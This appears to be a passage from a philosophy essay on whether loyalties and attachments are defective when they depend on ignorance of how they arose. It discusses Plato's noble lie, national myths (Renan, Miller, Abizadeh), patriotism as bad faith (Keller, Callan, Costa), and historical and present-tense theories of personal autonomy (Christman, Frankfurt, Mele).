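Rawls's publicity condition forbids a state to rely on a justification it has to hide, or on citizens' false beliefs about its principles, about whether its institutions follow them, or about the general facts that support them. The condition allows ordinary secrets, such as the date of a police raid, if the state can openly defend the rules for keeping them. It also allows a state to foster loyalty deliberately. For example, an army may march its recruits over a mountain to make them fond of one another, as long as it could disclose that purpose and the system would still work.

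A policy of staged rescues would be different, because it could only work in secret. But the commander in the example acted on his own and presumably broke regulations. His conduct was wrong, and the army should have prevented it, but it does not show that the army's principles depend on anyone's ignorance.

Private attachments lie further from what Rawls had in mind. He sought principles for a society's basic structure, its main political, economic and social institutions. In his later work, these principles do not apply directly to the internal life of associations such as churches and families, though they limit what associations may do. For example, a church need not elect its bishops, but it may not have people imprisoned for leaving. By the same reasoning, the law may protect the devoted man from hypnotists because he is a citizen with rights, but that would not show that anything is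 wrong with his devotion.

Rawls's reasons for publicity also lose much of their force between friends. Either of the two people from the concert can stop seeing the other. They can usually settle competing claims, such as who pays for dinner, without a public standard, and their friendship need not be stable for anyone else's sake. Families are a harder case, since a child cannot leave and her parents shape her more deeply than any government ministry does. Rawls counted the family as part of the basic structure for such reasons, and he held in his account of moral development that parents should explain their rules as far as a child can understand them. But he did not say that a child's love for her parents is defective if it could not survive her learning everything they did to win it.

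Extending the condition to private loyalties requires a premise that Rawls did not supply. The premise might be that people who ask for sacrifices in private life owe each other the same openness that a state owes its citizens. Scanlon's idea of justifying oneself to each person offers some support, since it applies to any two people and not only to citizens. With this premise one could criticise the commander for asking the recruit to go north, and perhaps the colleague for saying nothing about the seats.

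Even so, the criticism would be of how they treated other people. Criticizing the attachment itself requires the stronger premise that an attachment is sound only if its holder could learn its whole origin and still accept it. On this premise, the proud friend's attachment would be defective even if she never heard about the seats, because she could not accept it if she did. But this premise is in dispute, and Rawls's arguments give no reason to believe it of a friendship she could end with a phone call, because they concern laws that people must obey and a society they cannot easily leave.

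## Noble lies and national myths

People cannot easily leave a country, and rulers have often wanted them to love it as well as obey its laws. In Plato's *Republic*, Socrates proposes a false story to make the citizens of his ideal city loyal. Rawls's publicity condition excludes that story, but some philosophers have thought that modern nations need myths of their own.

### Born from the earth

Socrates first describes how the city would educate its soldiers from early childhood and choose its rulers from those who cared most steadily for the city's good. He is then so embarrassed by the story he wants to propose that his companion Glaucon has to coax it out of him. He would try to persuade the rulers, then the soldiers, and then everyone else that their upbringing was a kind of dream. In the story, while they thought they were having lessons, they were really underground, where the earth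 was forming them and their weapons. She sent them up when they were ready, so they should defend the land as "their mother and nurse" (quoted in LibreTexts' *The Myth of the Metals*) and treat one another as brothers.

This story would conceal the citizens' entire education, whereas the commander concealed only a loosened rope. That education makes the citizens loyal, since its songs and exercises teach them to care about the city. A citizen who believed the story would instead attribute her concern for the city to a birth that never happened.

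The education could itself be a reason for loyalty, so it is not obvious why it needs hiding. In Plato's *Crito*, Socrates is in prison awaiting execution. He imagines the laws of Athens reminding him that they provided for his upbringing, and he counts this among his reasons not to escape. But someone who knows that people chose to educate her can ask whether they chose well, what they wanted in return, and whether she would have loved another city just as much if she had grown up there. If she believes that the earth raised her, she has no reason to ask what it wanted in return.

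In the second half of the story, a god mixes gold into the people who are fit to rule, silver into the soldiers, and iron or bronze into the farmers and craftsmen. Rank is not strictly hereditary, because Socrates adds that golden parents sometimes have a bronze child. The rulers must send that child to join the farmers or craftsmen without pity, and they must promote a farmer's child who has gold in him. If the rulers assigned a man to a workshop, he would believe they had found out what he was made of and would be less likely to suspect that they had misjudged him.

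Glaucon doubts that anyone could make the first citizens believe this, but thinks their sons and later generations might. This affects what the story would conceal. The first citizens remember their lessons. Their grandchildren would know that they themselves had parents and teachers, and would presumably believe only that their ancestors came out of the ground. They would be mistaken about the city, because they would not know that its founders had designed its classes and customs to produce people like them.

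### Whether the rulers believe it

Socrates would like to persuade the rulers too. If he succeeded, then after a few generations rulers and farmers alike would sincerely teach children the story of the city's origin, whereas the commander knows what he is keeping from the recruit. Many citizens might still lose their loyalty if they learned from the founders' notes that the story was invented. A loyalty can therefore depend on ignorance even when nobody alive is responsible for that ignorance.

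It is less clear that the rulers could believe the story. Later in the dialogue, Socrates requires them to be philosophers who love truth and hate falsehood, and to train for years in mathematics and argument. People with that training might take the story as a fable about what citizens owe the city and one another. The farmers would still take it as history, so the city would again have a few people who understood the story and many who did not.

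Another of Socrates's proposals cannot work unless the rulers know the truth. He wants the best men and women to have children together as often as possible, and the worst as seldom as possible. The rulers would arrange this at festivals by drawing lots that they had secretly rigged, so that an inferior man who kept losing would blame his luck. Socrates compares such deception to a drug that only a doctor should prescribe. Only the rulers may know about the rigging, because otherwise the soldiers might turn against one another or against the rulers.

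The lottery protects the loyalty the soldiers already have, rather than creating a new one, by hiding something they would resent. A soldier who found out about the lots could still believe that the earth was his mother, but he would have good reason to stop trusting the rulers. If he learned instead that the birth story was false but that his rulers had sincerely believed it, he would have no grievance against anyone he knew.

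### What a nation has to forget

Few nations have founders who invented a story for them, but the French historian Ernest Renan thought that nations still depend on errors about the past. In *What is a Nation?*, a lecture he gave at the Sorbonne in 1882, he held that a nation needs a shared legacy of memories and a present desire to live together, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nationalism*. He called a nation's existence "an everyday plebiscite". He thought common interests could produce a trade treaty, but that people feel they belong together because they remember the same glories and sufferings.

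These memories have to be selective. Renan thought that forgetting, and even historical error, is essential to creating a nation, and that progress in historical research often endangers nations. He said every French citizen should have forgotten the massacre of Saint Bartholomew, in which Catholics killed thousands of Protestants in 1572, and the massacres in the south of France in the thirteenth century.

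Benedict Anderson, who wrote about nations as "imagined communities", noticed that Renan did not explain these massacres to his audience. Renan assumed they knew about the events he said they should have forgotten. If so, people can forget in Renan's sense and still know what happened. French people might know about the killings but think of them as a quarrel within the family, and no longer as something that Catholics did to Protestants. A loyalty that depends on this kind of forgetting would survive a teacher mentioning 1572. It is closer to the affection of the man who keeps the petrol out of his mind while he talks to his friend than to the recruit's loyalty.

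Renan was describing how nations hold together, not recommending that anyone deceive citizens. The historian Eric Hobsbawm concluded from the same passage that no serious historian of nations could be a committed political nationalist, because nationalism requires too much belief in what is plainly false.

### Miller and Archard in defence of myths

The political philosopher David Miller, in *In Defence of Nationality* (1993), accepted that national identities are partly mythical but argued that they answer a pressing modern need. He described a nation as a community constituted by mutual belief, among other things. If enough people believe that they form one nation and act accordingly, that goes a long way towards making them one, but their shared belief cannot change facts about the past, such as whether their ancestors won a battle.

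Miller defended national myths in *On Nationality* (1995), and Abizadeh discusses his defence at length in *Historical Truth, National Myths and Liberal Democracy* (2004). Miller thought it may not be rational to discard a false belief that does a lot to support valuable relations between people. He argued that national myths encourage people to live up to their ancestors' virtues and reassure them that they belong to a community that has lasted for generations. He cared most about how a national identity arose: whether citizens worked out their story in open discussion to which everyone could contribute, or an authority imposed it by repression and indoctrination.

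David Archard also defended nationalism, in "Myths, Lies and Historical Truth" (1995). Abizadeh reports Archard's observation that myths tend to endure even when critics attack them with good arguments. People may stop believing a myth but stay as attached to their country as before, in which case their loyalty did not depend on ignorance. Or they may keep believing it because they have never taken in the criticism. Their loyalty is then still untested, so its survival shows very little.

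### Abizadeh's objection

Abizadeh asks whether someone who accepts the norms of liberal democracy can consistently defend national myths. He begins with Miller's suggestion that people have obligations to their compatriots because of sacrifices earlier generations made. Such sacrifices can create a debt only if someone actually made them. Suppose a northern province pays extra taxes because its people believe that southerners once went hungry to feed the north during a siege. If this never happened, the northerners do not owe the south repayment, though they may still have good reasons to help.

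His main argument is about whether open discussion could make false myths acceptable. It runs roughly as follows:

1. The citizens discuss their history in order to settle on the version that would be most useful to believe.
2. A false version is useful only if people think it is true, so speakers who know it is false have to be insincere.
3. If everyone knows that speakers are insincere, nobody believes them, and the discussion defeats its own purpose.
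4. If only a few people know, they are misleading everyone else about history and about what the discussion is for.

The fourth possibility is incompatible with discussion among equals. Abizadeh remarks that citizens would believe the products of a Ministry of Myth only if they thought these came from a Ministry of Truth. He likens this to what Williams called Government House utilitarianism. He also cites a new Pentagon office that, according to a New York Times report in February 2002, planned to feed disinformation to the foreign press. Within a week the defence secretary, Donald Rumsfeld, declared the office closed, saying that the reports had made it impossible for it to function.

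Abizadeh also considers a case in which everyone wants the myth. A country of two groups has won a war against an invader, and then learns that many members of the minority betrayed their fellow citizens under threat of death. The majority is bitter and the minority ashamed. They vote together to forge documents and close the archives so that their descendants will never know. One might compare them to Ulysses, who had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could not follow the Sirens, though they are limiting what people can know rather than what they themselves can do later. Their grandchildren would have to be mistaken about the archives as well as the war. The voters' own loyalty does not depend on ignorance, since they know what they have hidden, but the loyalty of their grandchildren, who had no vote, may depend on it.

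Miller expected that myths that emerge from open discussion would rarely deny historical facts outright. Abizadeh agrees, but says the reason is that people in an open discussion object to false claims because they are false. He argues that Miller therefore relies on a standard of truth that Miller said the discussion could do without.

Abizadeh's objection is strong against any policy of making myths, but weaker against myths that nobody designed. A woman who repeats what her grandmother told her about a siege and the neighbours who agree with her are all sincere, so their discussion does not require an elite that knows better. Abizadeh can object only that the state must not protect their version from historians who dispute it.

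### Which myths make a loyalty depend on ignorance

Abizadeh distinguishes four kinds of myth:

- A lie is a historical claim that is false.
- An embellishment adds details for which there is no evidence either way.
- An omission leaves out facts that would change how people understand the events they remember.
- A story in the literary sense makes no claim to be history. Many Jews and Christians read some biblical narratives like this.

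Myths of the first three kinds support a national identity only if people take them for history. One of Abizadeh's examples of a lie is the belief that Hawaii joined the United States voluntarily, though the United States annexed it by force. Suppose an American values her country because she thinks that every part of it joined freely. Her reason is false, and she may lose her attachment when she learns about Hawaii. Another American may be ashamed to hear of it but stay attached, because she values the country for her neighbours and the constitution. So even a lie makes a loyalty depend on ignorance only if the false claim is an essential part of the reason the person would give for her loyalty.

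Embellishments are less likely to do this. If a historian shows that nobody recorded a general's famous last words, the general may still have said them. A citizen who liked to believe the story has lost her evidence for it, but her loyalty will probably survive unless it rested on those words.

An omission can make a loyalty depend on ignorance even if everything the person has heard is true. Abizadeh describes a history of Canada in which French and English settlers founded a bilingual state by agreement. Someone might be proud of Canada for that reason without knowing that the settlers drove Aboriginal peoples off the land or subjugated them. If she finds out, she cannot still believe that the founding rested on the consent of the people who lived there.

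But every history leaves things out. Abizadeh accepts the philosopher Arthur Danto's argument that historians must select what matters, and that a record of everything that happened would not be a narrative. He therefore asks whether the missing facts are significant by the account's own standards, and whether those standards suit how people use the account. Suppose three people signed a contract, and two of them later married. A story of their romance can leave out the third signatory, but a witness in a lawsuit over the contract cannot. Similarly, a history of relations between the French and the English might reasonably give little space to Aboriginal peoples, but an account of who Canadians are cannot leave them out.

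People who know that a story is fiction are not misled about history, but they may not know why someone told it to them. Suppose everyone in a port knows that the ballad of the drowned bell-ringer is fiction, but nobody knows that the harbour company commissioned it to discourage strikes. A docker whose love of the port began with that ballad might feel differently about the port and the ballad if he found out. True history can also be used to produce loyalty. A ministry might fill textbooks with accurate accounts of a battle because it wants more volunteers for the army. So a citizen can find out that a myth is false, or that someone used it to produce loyalty, without finding out the other.

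### Patriots who deceive themselves

In all these cases, citizens get their myths from other people. In *Patriotism as bad faith*, Keller (2005) argued that patriots hide something from themselves. He opens his later chapter *Against patriotism* by admitting that when a football umpire rules against Geelong, the team he supports, he will probably believe the decision is wrong, even though the umpire is close to the play and he is far away in the stands.

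Keller thinks patriotism is prone to a more serious version of this. A man can be loyal to his father without thinking his father has any special merits, but a patriot has to believe that her country has real virtues, and she cites them when asked why she loves it. Yet she would not transfer her loyalty to a neighbouring country that turned out to have more of the same virtues. She is loyal in the first place because the country is hers, and this gives her a motive to believe good things about it whether or not the evidence supports them. She cannot admit this motive and remain a patriot, so she conceals it from herself. Keller calls this bad faith, and he thinks it creates a presumption that patriotism is a vice.

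Sometimes the belief has almost no content apart from the loyalty. Lowenthal (1998) repeats an example in *Fabricating Heritage* about the Monroe Doctrine, the nineteenth-century American policy of opposing European colonisation in the Americas. In the example, people who are asked whether they believe in the doctrine don't dare say they don't know what it is, because every good American is supposed to believe in it.

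Keller's patriot differs from Plato's farmer in that she conceals the truth from herself. The farmer could be blameless, and a traveller with the right documents could correct his mistake. The patriot already has the evidence, or could easily get it, and more of it may only give her more to explain away. No ruler has wronged her, but other people may have a complaint against her, such as villagers who describe what her country's army did and whom she refuses to believe. She also fits the definition of ignorance-dependence awkwardly, since she partly knows the fact she is avoiding.

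The order of causes also differs, since the recruit's belief about the rescue produced her loyalty, while the loyalty of Keller's patriot produces her beliefs. The recruit's loyalty may therefore end when her belief does. If the patriot honestly faced the origin of her beliefs, she would have to give up some of her opinions about her country, but whatever moved her to form them might remain. Keller would say she was no longer a patriot, but he allows that someone can love a country without admiring it. His example is the journalist Rian Malan, who cared deeply about South Africa under apartheid but thought its national project was rotten. So Keller's argument may show that the patriot's good opinion of her country depends on her not understanding where that opinion comes from, without showing that her love does.

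Real cases often mix the two kinds of concealment. *Patriotism Without Bad Faith* (Callan 2011) quotes the writer Paul Fussell on young American infantrymen in the Second World War, who went to Europe believing their country made the best weapons in the world. The more observant ones noticed the German machine guns were better, which they found demoralising and had trouble explaining away in front of the others.

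### Replies to Keller

A patriot might answer Keller that she needs no reason to love her country except that it is her home. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Patriotism* (2009) considers this reply and cites J. G. Zimmermann's remark that such love is often only that of an ass for its stall. Such love may not be admirable, but it involves no self-deception, because the patriot no longer claims that her country is a good one.

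In a more ambitious reply, Callan distinguishes the state from the community of people who live in a territory over generations, and thinks patriots should love the community. His example is Zarah Ghahramani, an Iranian student whom the authorities imprisoned and tortured after she joined protests. In her cell she consoled herself with the thought that if she lived, she would still have Iran. According to Callan, the worth of the lives of more than seventy million people and a reasonable hope that they can create just institutions justify her love. She does not have to believe anything flattering about Iran's past, so she has no reason to protect such beliefs from evidence.

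Costa (2011), in *The Fragility of Patriotism*, doubts that hope is always so safe. Many unjust governments have wide popular support, and where conditions are very hostile, a patriot who insists that her people will create just institutions may be refusing to face the facts. Costa also thinks Keller overstates his case. Patriots may have learned false stories from parents and teachers they trusted, and it is not bad faith to believe such people. It is also not bad faith to fit new evidence into existing beliefs, as scientists often do, unless one keeps doing so however strong the evidence becomes.

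Her main example comes from Callan's essay. The poet Anthony Hecht served in the American infantry in the Second World War. He saw his company's machine guns kill a group of German women and children approaching under white flags, and then heard the men spend the day making excuses. He said that morning left him without any patriotism. Costa infers that his earlier patriotism was probably sincere and free of bad faith, since it ended when he saw compelling evidence. She concludes that honest patriotism has to be fragile. But Hecht lost his patriotism because of what his compatriots did, not because he learned how he had come to love his country. His case shows that patriotism can respond to evidence, but not that it depends on ignorance of its origin.

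### Knowing the myth and staying attached

Most historians doubt that William Tell existed, but his statue still stands in the Swiss town of Altdorf. A woman who agrees with the historians can take her children to see it and be as fond of Switzerland as her grandfather, who believed the whole legend.

The shared story may be part of what sustains her attachment. Abizadeh suggests that a myth people treat as literature can support a national identity by giving them a common language and reference points instead of common beliefs. But this can hardly be enough, because people who love the same novel also share reference points and don't pay for one another's hospitals.

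The story may also express an ideal. In the legend, Tell refuses to bow to a tyrant's hat on a pole, and one can admire this even in a fictional character. Abizadeh thinks a myth needs some such appeal, because once citizens are free to challenge it, it can no longer move them simply by going unquestioned. But other countries also have brave heroes in their legends, and the woman is not attached to those countries. As with Keller's patriot, the virtues she admires don't explain why she is loyal to this country in particular.

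Her actual relationship with the country explains this better. Alasdair MacIntyre's *Is Patriotism a Virtue* (1984) groups patriotism with friendship and marital fidelity, as a regard for a particular person or group that rests on a shared history. The woman went to school with other Swiss people, votes with them, and helped clear mud from their cellars after a flood. She acquired these reasons for loyalty later, and they would be real even if the legend first made her care. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, however, MacIntyre thought true patriotism must exempt some of a nation's large projects from criticism, and he granted that this made it a fundamentally irrational attitude.

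Renan's everyday plebiscite depends on people wanting to live together, and he thought shared memories gave them that desire. People could know the truth about their past and still want to live together, but if Renan was right, a nation that corrected its memories would need something else to sustain the desire. The most likely source is the experience of having lived together for years.

Some citizens will find it harder than others to stay loyal after giving up a national myth. A Canadian of French or English descent who stops believing the story of two founding nations still has a reason for loyalty, because the country has mostly treated her well. An Aboriginal Canadian may never have had that story as a reason for loyalty, and perhaps could become attached to Canada only after other Canadians stopped telling it. Citizens of Plato's city would probably differ in the same way. Those who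 learned that the earth had not borne them would still have grown up together and could go on treating one another as brothers. But a farmer whose rulers had justified his lower rank by telling him he was made of bronze would want to know how they had really decided it.

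## Whether the holder would keep the attachment if she knew its history

A farmer in Plato's city who was told he was born with bronze in him, and then learns that nobody is, may decide that he likes farming and would have chosen it anyway, while a neighbour who learns the same thing may feel that his love of the city was never really his own.

Some philosophers of personal autonomy think that reactions like these help to show whether an attachment is a person's own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002) explains autonomy as self-government and notes that philosophers disagree widely about what this requires. Rawls gave no reason to think that a private attachment is sound only if its holder could learn its whole origin and accept it. A theory of autonomy might give one, because it applies to friendships as much as to laws. If such a theory is right, a loyalty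 could be defective because it is not fully the holder's own, even if its grounds are true and nobody has lied.

### Whether she would have resisted

When we ask how well someone's life is going, we assume that her values are in some sense her own. But nobody forms her values without outside influence, as Christman (1991) pointed out in *Autonomy and Personal History*. A theory of autonomy therefore has to accept some of these influences and explain what is wrong with others.

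Christman proposed to ask what the person would have made of the process that formed her desire. Mele (1993), in *History and Personal Autonomy*, quotes the conditions in full. Slightly simplified, they say that a person is autonomous with respect to a desire if:

1. She did not resist the development of the desire when she attended to it, or would not have resisted if she had attended to it.
2. Her lack of resistance did not come about, or would not have come about, under the influence of factors that inhibit self-reflection.
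3. Her reflection is at least minimally rational and involves no self-deception.

Clause 1 is about the process, not its result. A man may be glad that he speaks French and still resent the aunt who locked him in a room with a grammar book. The words "would not have resisted" cover people who never thought about the process. A girl whose mother plays Schubert every evening may not notice that this is shaping her taste, but she probably wouldn't have minded if she had.

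Clause 2 deals with people who did not resist because they were unable to think clearly. Visitors to a religious retreat who sleep three hours a night may accept everything they hear only because they are exhausted. Clause 3 excludes the man who joins a party to impress a neighbour and tells himself that he has always admired its housing policy.

As worded, Christman's condition seems to be about the person as she was while the desire was forming, whereas dependence on ignorance concerns what she would do if she found out now. The sullen grandson would certainly have resisted at fifteen if he had seen why his grandmother was so discouraging about the workshop, but at thirty he would laugh about it. So his affection for his great-uncle does not depend on ignorance, but it seems to fail Christman's condition. Christman could answer that refusing whatever one's grandmother recommends is not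 even minimally rational, though plenty of rational adults also dislike being steered.

Mele objected that a good history is not enough. Weimer (2009), in *Beyond History*, discusses Mele's example of Alice, an addiction specialist who decides after careful thought to become addicted to heroin to study the experience from the inside. She developed the desire autonomously, but when she later judges the experiment too dangerous and wants to be rid of the craving, she can't. The same could happen to a nun who took her vows after long reflection and finds at forty that she no longer believes in the order, yet cannot bring herself to disobey it.

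### Whether she would be alienated

When he replied to Mele, Christman (1993), in *Defending Historical Autonomy*, admitted in a note that his focus on desires had been narrow. In *The Politics of Persons* (2009) he offered a revised account that covers a person's "basic organizing values and commitments", which would include most serious loyalties. Quante (2012), in *Autonomous by default*, quotes its five conditions. In simpler words, a person is autonomous with respect to a commitment if:

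1. She has the abilities she needs to form effective intentions on the basis of it.
2. She can, in general, reflect critically on it and on her other basic motives.
3. We can suppose that she reflects on it at length, in a variety of conditions, in the light of an adequate description of how it arose.
4. She would not then be alienated from it. To be alienated is to feel and judge that the commitment cannot be part of an acceptable story of her life, given who she has been over time.
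5. Nothing distorts the reflection we are imagining.

This comes close to asking what would happen if the history were disclosed. The sergeant's letter would give the recruit the sort of description that condition 3 mentions. But Christman meant alienation to be a strong reaction, in which someone feels constrained by a trait and decidedly wants to repudiate it. Earlier theories had relied on whether people identify with their attitudes, which he found ambiguous. Identifying with a trait could mean merely recognising that one has it, which is too little for autonomy, or approving of it wholeheartedly, which is more than most people can manage. A woman with her father's sarcasm may not be proud of it, but if she has no wish to repudiate it, Christman would count it as hers.

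Alienation also requires both a feeling and a judgement. The woman who could no longer enjoy a song after reading about the committee behind it thought no worse of the song, and she did not judge that her love of it had no place in her life. She was therefore not alienated from it. So an attachment can depend on ignorance and still meet Christman's later conditions.

Since condition 3 is hypothetical, a man could meet it without ever wondering why he follows his party. A reviewer of *The Politics of Persons* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews found this too extreme and thought that autonomy requires at least some actual reflection.

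### The view that only the present matters

Harry Frankfurt thought that history was irrelevant. In "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person" (1971), he distinguished wanting something from wanting that desire to move one to act. One addict hates his craving and takes the drug against his will, while another is glad of his craving and takes it willingly, though neither could stop. The two differ in how their present desires fit together.

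Mele (2025), in *Moral Responsibility*, quotes later passages in which Frankfurt applied this idea to responsibility. If a man is wholeheartedly behind a desire, and it fits reasonably well with the rest of his mind, then for holding him responsible "it really does not matter how he got that way". Frankfurt was not discussing loyalty here, but the idea extends naturally to it. The recruit's loyalty would be her own for as long as she stood behind it. If she heard about the rope and stopped standing behind it, her loyalty would end, but that would not show that it had ever been anyone else's.

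Frankfurt's view is attractive because nobody chooses the causes that first shape her character. Garnett (2015) describes how some philosophers use this point to argue that people are not free if natural forces determine their actions. They say that if someone can be free when natural forces determine everything she does, it should make no difference if another person determined it instead. They expect us to find this conclusion absurd, but Frankfurt accepted it.

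Mele's case of Ann and Beth is meant to show what is wrong with accepting this. As Bales (2024) retells it in *Against Willing Servitude*, Ann is an industrious graduate student, while Beth is less industrious but thriving in her own way. The dean cannot stand this, so he hypnotises Beth and makes her Ann's psychological twin in the relevant respects, so that both women now care about the same things to the same degree. Intuitively, Ann governs herself and Beth does not. If so, the difference must lie in their histories, because the two are now alike in the relevant respects. In Mele's later, starker cases, someone who worked hard to become exceptionally kind wakes up with the values of a ruthless killer.

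According to Weimer, people who think that only the present matters can either say that Beth is now as autonomous as Ann or look for a present difference between them. David Shoemaker, for example, suggested that people under mind control cannot critically reflect on the attitudes implanted in them. Weimer answers that the dean could leave Beth's capacity for reflection alone. He need only make her love of work so central that she judges everything else by it. If she then asks herself whether to take Sundays off, she will conclude that doing so would be bad for philosophy.

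Denying a difference may become more plausible with time. On the morning after the hypnosis, it is hard to believe that Beth is running her own life. But after she has taught and written for twenty years, and often thought about whether to go on, it would be strange to tell her that none of it was hers.

### The three cases

Whether the recruit passes Christman's tests depends on how much of the history she is told. She attended to the process as she knew it. She slipped, the commander jumped in, she felt grateful, and she resisted none of this. If that is the whole process, she meets his 1991 condition. But she would have resisted becoming grateful if she had known about the rope, so the condition gives a sensible result only if the description includes it. This is a good reason for the later version to ask for an adequate description. Clause 2 does not help here, because the commander gave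 her a false belief without impairing her ability to reflect.

The friends who would laugh about the seats would not have resisted the seating plan, but the proud friend would have moved to another row.

The devoted man would presumably have refused the session if anyone had asked him. He did not resist while under hypnosis, but hypnosis inhibits reflection, so by clause 2 his lack of resistance doesn't count. His present situation is less clear. Suppose he finds the hypnotist's invoice and judges that his devotion should have no place in his life, but feels as devoted as ever. Strictly speaking, he is not alienated, because he rejects the devotion in judgement but not in feeling.

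| Step | Staged rescue | Arranged friendship | Implanted devotion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would the holder have resisted at the time, knowing everything? | Yes | No, except for the proud friend | Yes |
| Did anything inhibit reflection? | No, but she lacked a fact | No | Yes, the hypnosis |
| Result on Christman's 1991 condition | Not her own | Their own, except for the proud friend's | Not his own |
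| Knowing everything now, would the holder feel and judge that it must go? | Yes, unless she has found other grounds | No, though the proud friend might | He may judge so without feeling so |
| Result on Christman's 2009 conditions | Not her own, unless she has found other grounds | Their own, though perhaps not the proud friend's | Unclear |
| Is the holder wholeheartedly behind it before finding out? | Yes | Yes | Yes, once it fits with his other concerns |
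| Result on Frankfurt's view | Her own | Their own | His own |

### Recoiling from a harmless origin

Suppose a father reads that a hormone that helped him bond with his newborn daughter also helps voles to pair off. The thought disgusts him and comes back whenever he picks her up. Most fathers would get over this in a day. But if he never did, and came to reject his love as an animal reflex, he would be alienated from it, and Christman's later account would imply that it was not autonomous. Yet his neighbor, who has the same hormone and loves his own daughter, has not read about the voles. It is hard to believe that only one of the two men loves his child autonomously.

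The case of the proud friend raises the same difficulty. Her friendship with the man she met at the concert has the same history for both of them, but his side of it passes the test and hers may fail.

Christman could accept this result, because his conditions refer to who a person has been over time. Suppose the proud friend left home at seventeen to escape a father who arranged everything for her, and has since built her life around making her own choices. Then her reaction is more than a passing sulk, because an arranged friendship might have no place in her life as she understands it. But this shows only that the friendship does not fit her picture of herself. It is still a good friendship, and she might do better to change that picture.

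Christman acknowledged a related problem in *Autonomy, Self-Knowledge, and Liberal Legitimacy*, an essay published before *The Politics of Persons*. Theories that require self-reflection seem to assume more self-knowledge than most people can achieve, and the reflection can itself disturb people's commitments. When it does, someone's recoil may be an effect of reflecting rather than a response to what she reflected on.

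One repair is to treat pride and disgust as distortions, which condition 5 excludes. But somebody has to decide which reactions are distortions. If we ignore the father's disgust because the hormone is harmless, we have judged the origin without relying on his opinion of it.

Another repair counts only very deep alienation. Quante argues that Christman wavers on how deep it must be. On one reading, people fail only if they cannot present even a minimally settled sense of themselves to others. The father and the proud friend would then pass, but so would most people with a grievance. The recruit might be furious for a month and still know who she is. Quante thinks this makes the requirement too weak. But if milder alienation also counts, the requirement becomes about as demanding as the theories Christman wanted to replace.

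Quante recommends a "default-and-challenge" structure, most naturally read as treating people's attitudes as their own until someone gives a good reason to doubt it. That suits ordinary life, in which nobody asks a father to prove that his love is autonomous. A loosened rope or a hypnotist's invoice would be a good reason to ask for proof, but two concert seats would hardly be one. This repair still needs an account of what makes a challenge good, and that account can't rest only on the holder's own reaction.

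### Approval that the engineer installed

A more thorough hypnotist could have given the devoted man, along with his devotion, a belief that founders may do whatever keeps their firms together and a tendency to find hypnosis funny. When the man finds the invoice, it amuses him. He has an accurate account of what happened, thinks about it for a month, and feels no wish to change.

His devotion no longer depends on ignorance, and it seems to meet Christman's later conditions. Frankfurt's view gives no reason to object either, since the man is wholehearted. Yet the founder has interfered with his mind more than in the original story. If surviving disclosure made an attachment sound, someone could repair a dubious loyalty by interfering further with the holder's mind.

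Any theory that relies on the holder's approval faces the same difficulty. Hyun (1999), in *Individual Autonomy and Authenticity*, observes that a person's approval of her own desires may be a product of indoctrination and manipulation, so appealing to ever higher levels of approval guarantees nothing. Weimer objects similarly to Christman's later version. What someone would say after imagined reflection depends on the mind she has now, so twins like Ann and Beth would give the same answers whatever their histories.

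Christman's 1991 condition does better here, because the man, as he was before the session, would have resisted all of it. But a patient founder could get around this too, by spending three years on retreats and speeches that turn the man into someone who would gladly be hypnotized. We would then have to ask whether he would have resisted the retreats. With an adult, we can keep going back until we reach a time before the founder shaped his opinions. But if a woman was born in a commune that teaches its children to approve of how it teaches them, the only earlier self we can go back to is a baby with no views about how she should be taught.

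One of several proposed repairs is Gerald Dworkin's requirement of procedural independence. As Vice (1999) explains in *Personal Autonomy*, Dworkin thought that a person must identify with her values after critical reflection, and that no influence may make this process alien to her. This excludes the thorough hypnotist, but it doesn't say which influences are alien. That question is hard because, as Bales explains, if every outside cause is illegitimate, nobody has ever been autonomous, but if none is, there is nothing wrong with hypnosis.

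Hyun's own answer is that authentic values have a causal history free of things like coercion and manipulation. This also rules out the case of the thorough hypnotist, but the test no longer depends on what the holder thinks, so the attachment of the man with the framed invoice has a bad history whether or not he minds.

Mele offered a more detailed account. As Weimer reports it, a person's attitude is compelled, roughly, when she acquired it in a way that bypassed her capacities for controlling her own mental life, such as her ability to assess and revise her values, and she is practically unable to give it up as a result. She is practically unable to give it up in the sense that she cannot bring about the conditions that would let her do so, and they will not arise by themselves.

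Mele's account suggests one way ignorance could matter. If the devoted man would lose his devotion on learning about the session, in one sense he can shed it. But he can't set out to learn about something he has no reason to suspect. Unless the invoice is about to turn up anyway, he is arguably stuck with the devotion because he doesn't know where it came from. The recruit's case is different because the commander gave her a false premise rather than bypassing her judgement, so we have to explain what is wrong with her loyalty in terms of deception.

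Bales prefers to call an outside influence on someone's desires illegitimate when it shows a lack of respect for her agency. The founder and the commander both used someone as a tool, whereas the colleague who chose the seats was trying to do the friends a kindness. This seems right about how each behaved, but only a person can be disrespectful. If a fever had left the man with the same devotion, nobody would have disrespected him, yet his judgement would have contributed just as little to it.

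One might also set aside whatever the engineer installed and ask what the rest of the person thinks. Without the belief about founders or the new sense of humour, the man with the framed invoice would probably be appalled. This is the most promising repair when the engineer changed only a few things. It is harder to apply to Beth, because the dean altered the values by which she judges everything else.

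### People with no earlier self

Mele imagined Athena, who magically comes into existence as an adult with all her beliefs, desires and values in place. If we set aside what was installed in her, nothing would be left, and no earlier Athena could have resisted. She could be said to meet Christman's 1991 condition because nobody resisted, or to fail it because nobody was there to attend to the process, but neither answer tells us much. Under his later conditions, we can at least ask Athena herself, but everything she would use to answer came from the same source as the values we are asking about.

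Mele added that Athena can shed any of her values. He thought that, other things being equal, nothing would then stop her from holding them autonomously, though he doesn't claim such a being is possible. This is one reason he prefers a negative historical condition for moral responsibility, which requires only that a person not have a certain kind of history. Beth has the wrong kind, since someone replaced values of her own without her consent, while Athena has no history at all. Mele quotes a similar view from Ishtiyaque Haji, who held that responsibility doesn't require a past, but that "should one have a past, it must be a past of a certain sort".

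Ordinary children are a little like Athena, because their first values come from genes and parents. Michael McKenna has argued that children's first values are a matter of luck, and that how they got them makes no difference to whether they are slightly responsible for their first moral acts. Mele is less sure. He imagines a nice little boy called Mickey, whom manipulators turn into a rascal overnight. The next morning Mickey is gleefully unkind to someone. It seems unfair to blame him, even though he was never responsible for having been nice. Mele thinks this is partly because Mickey had already begun to adjust his own behaviour by learning from its results. So even a four-year-old may have developed enough of a self for manipulators to override it.

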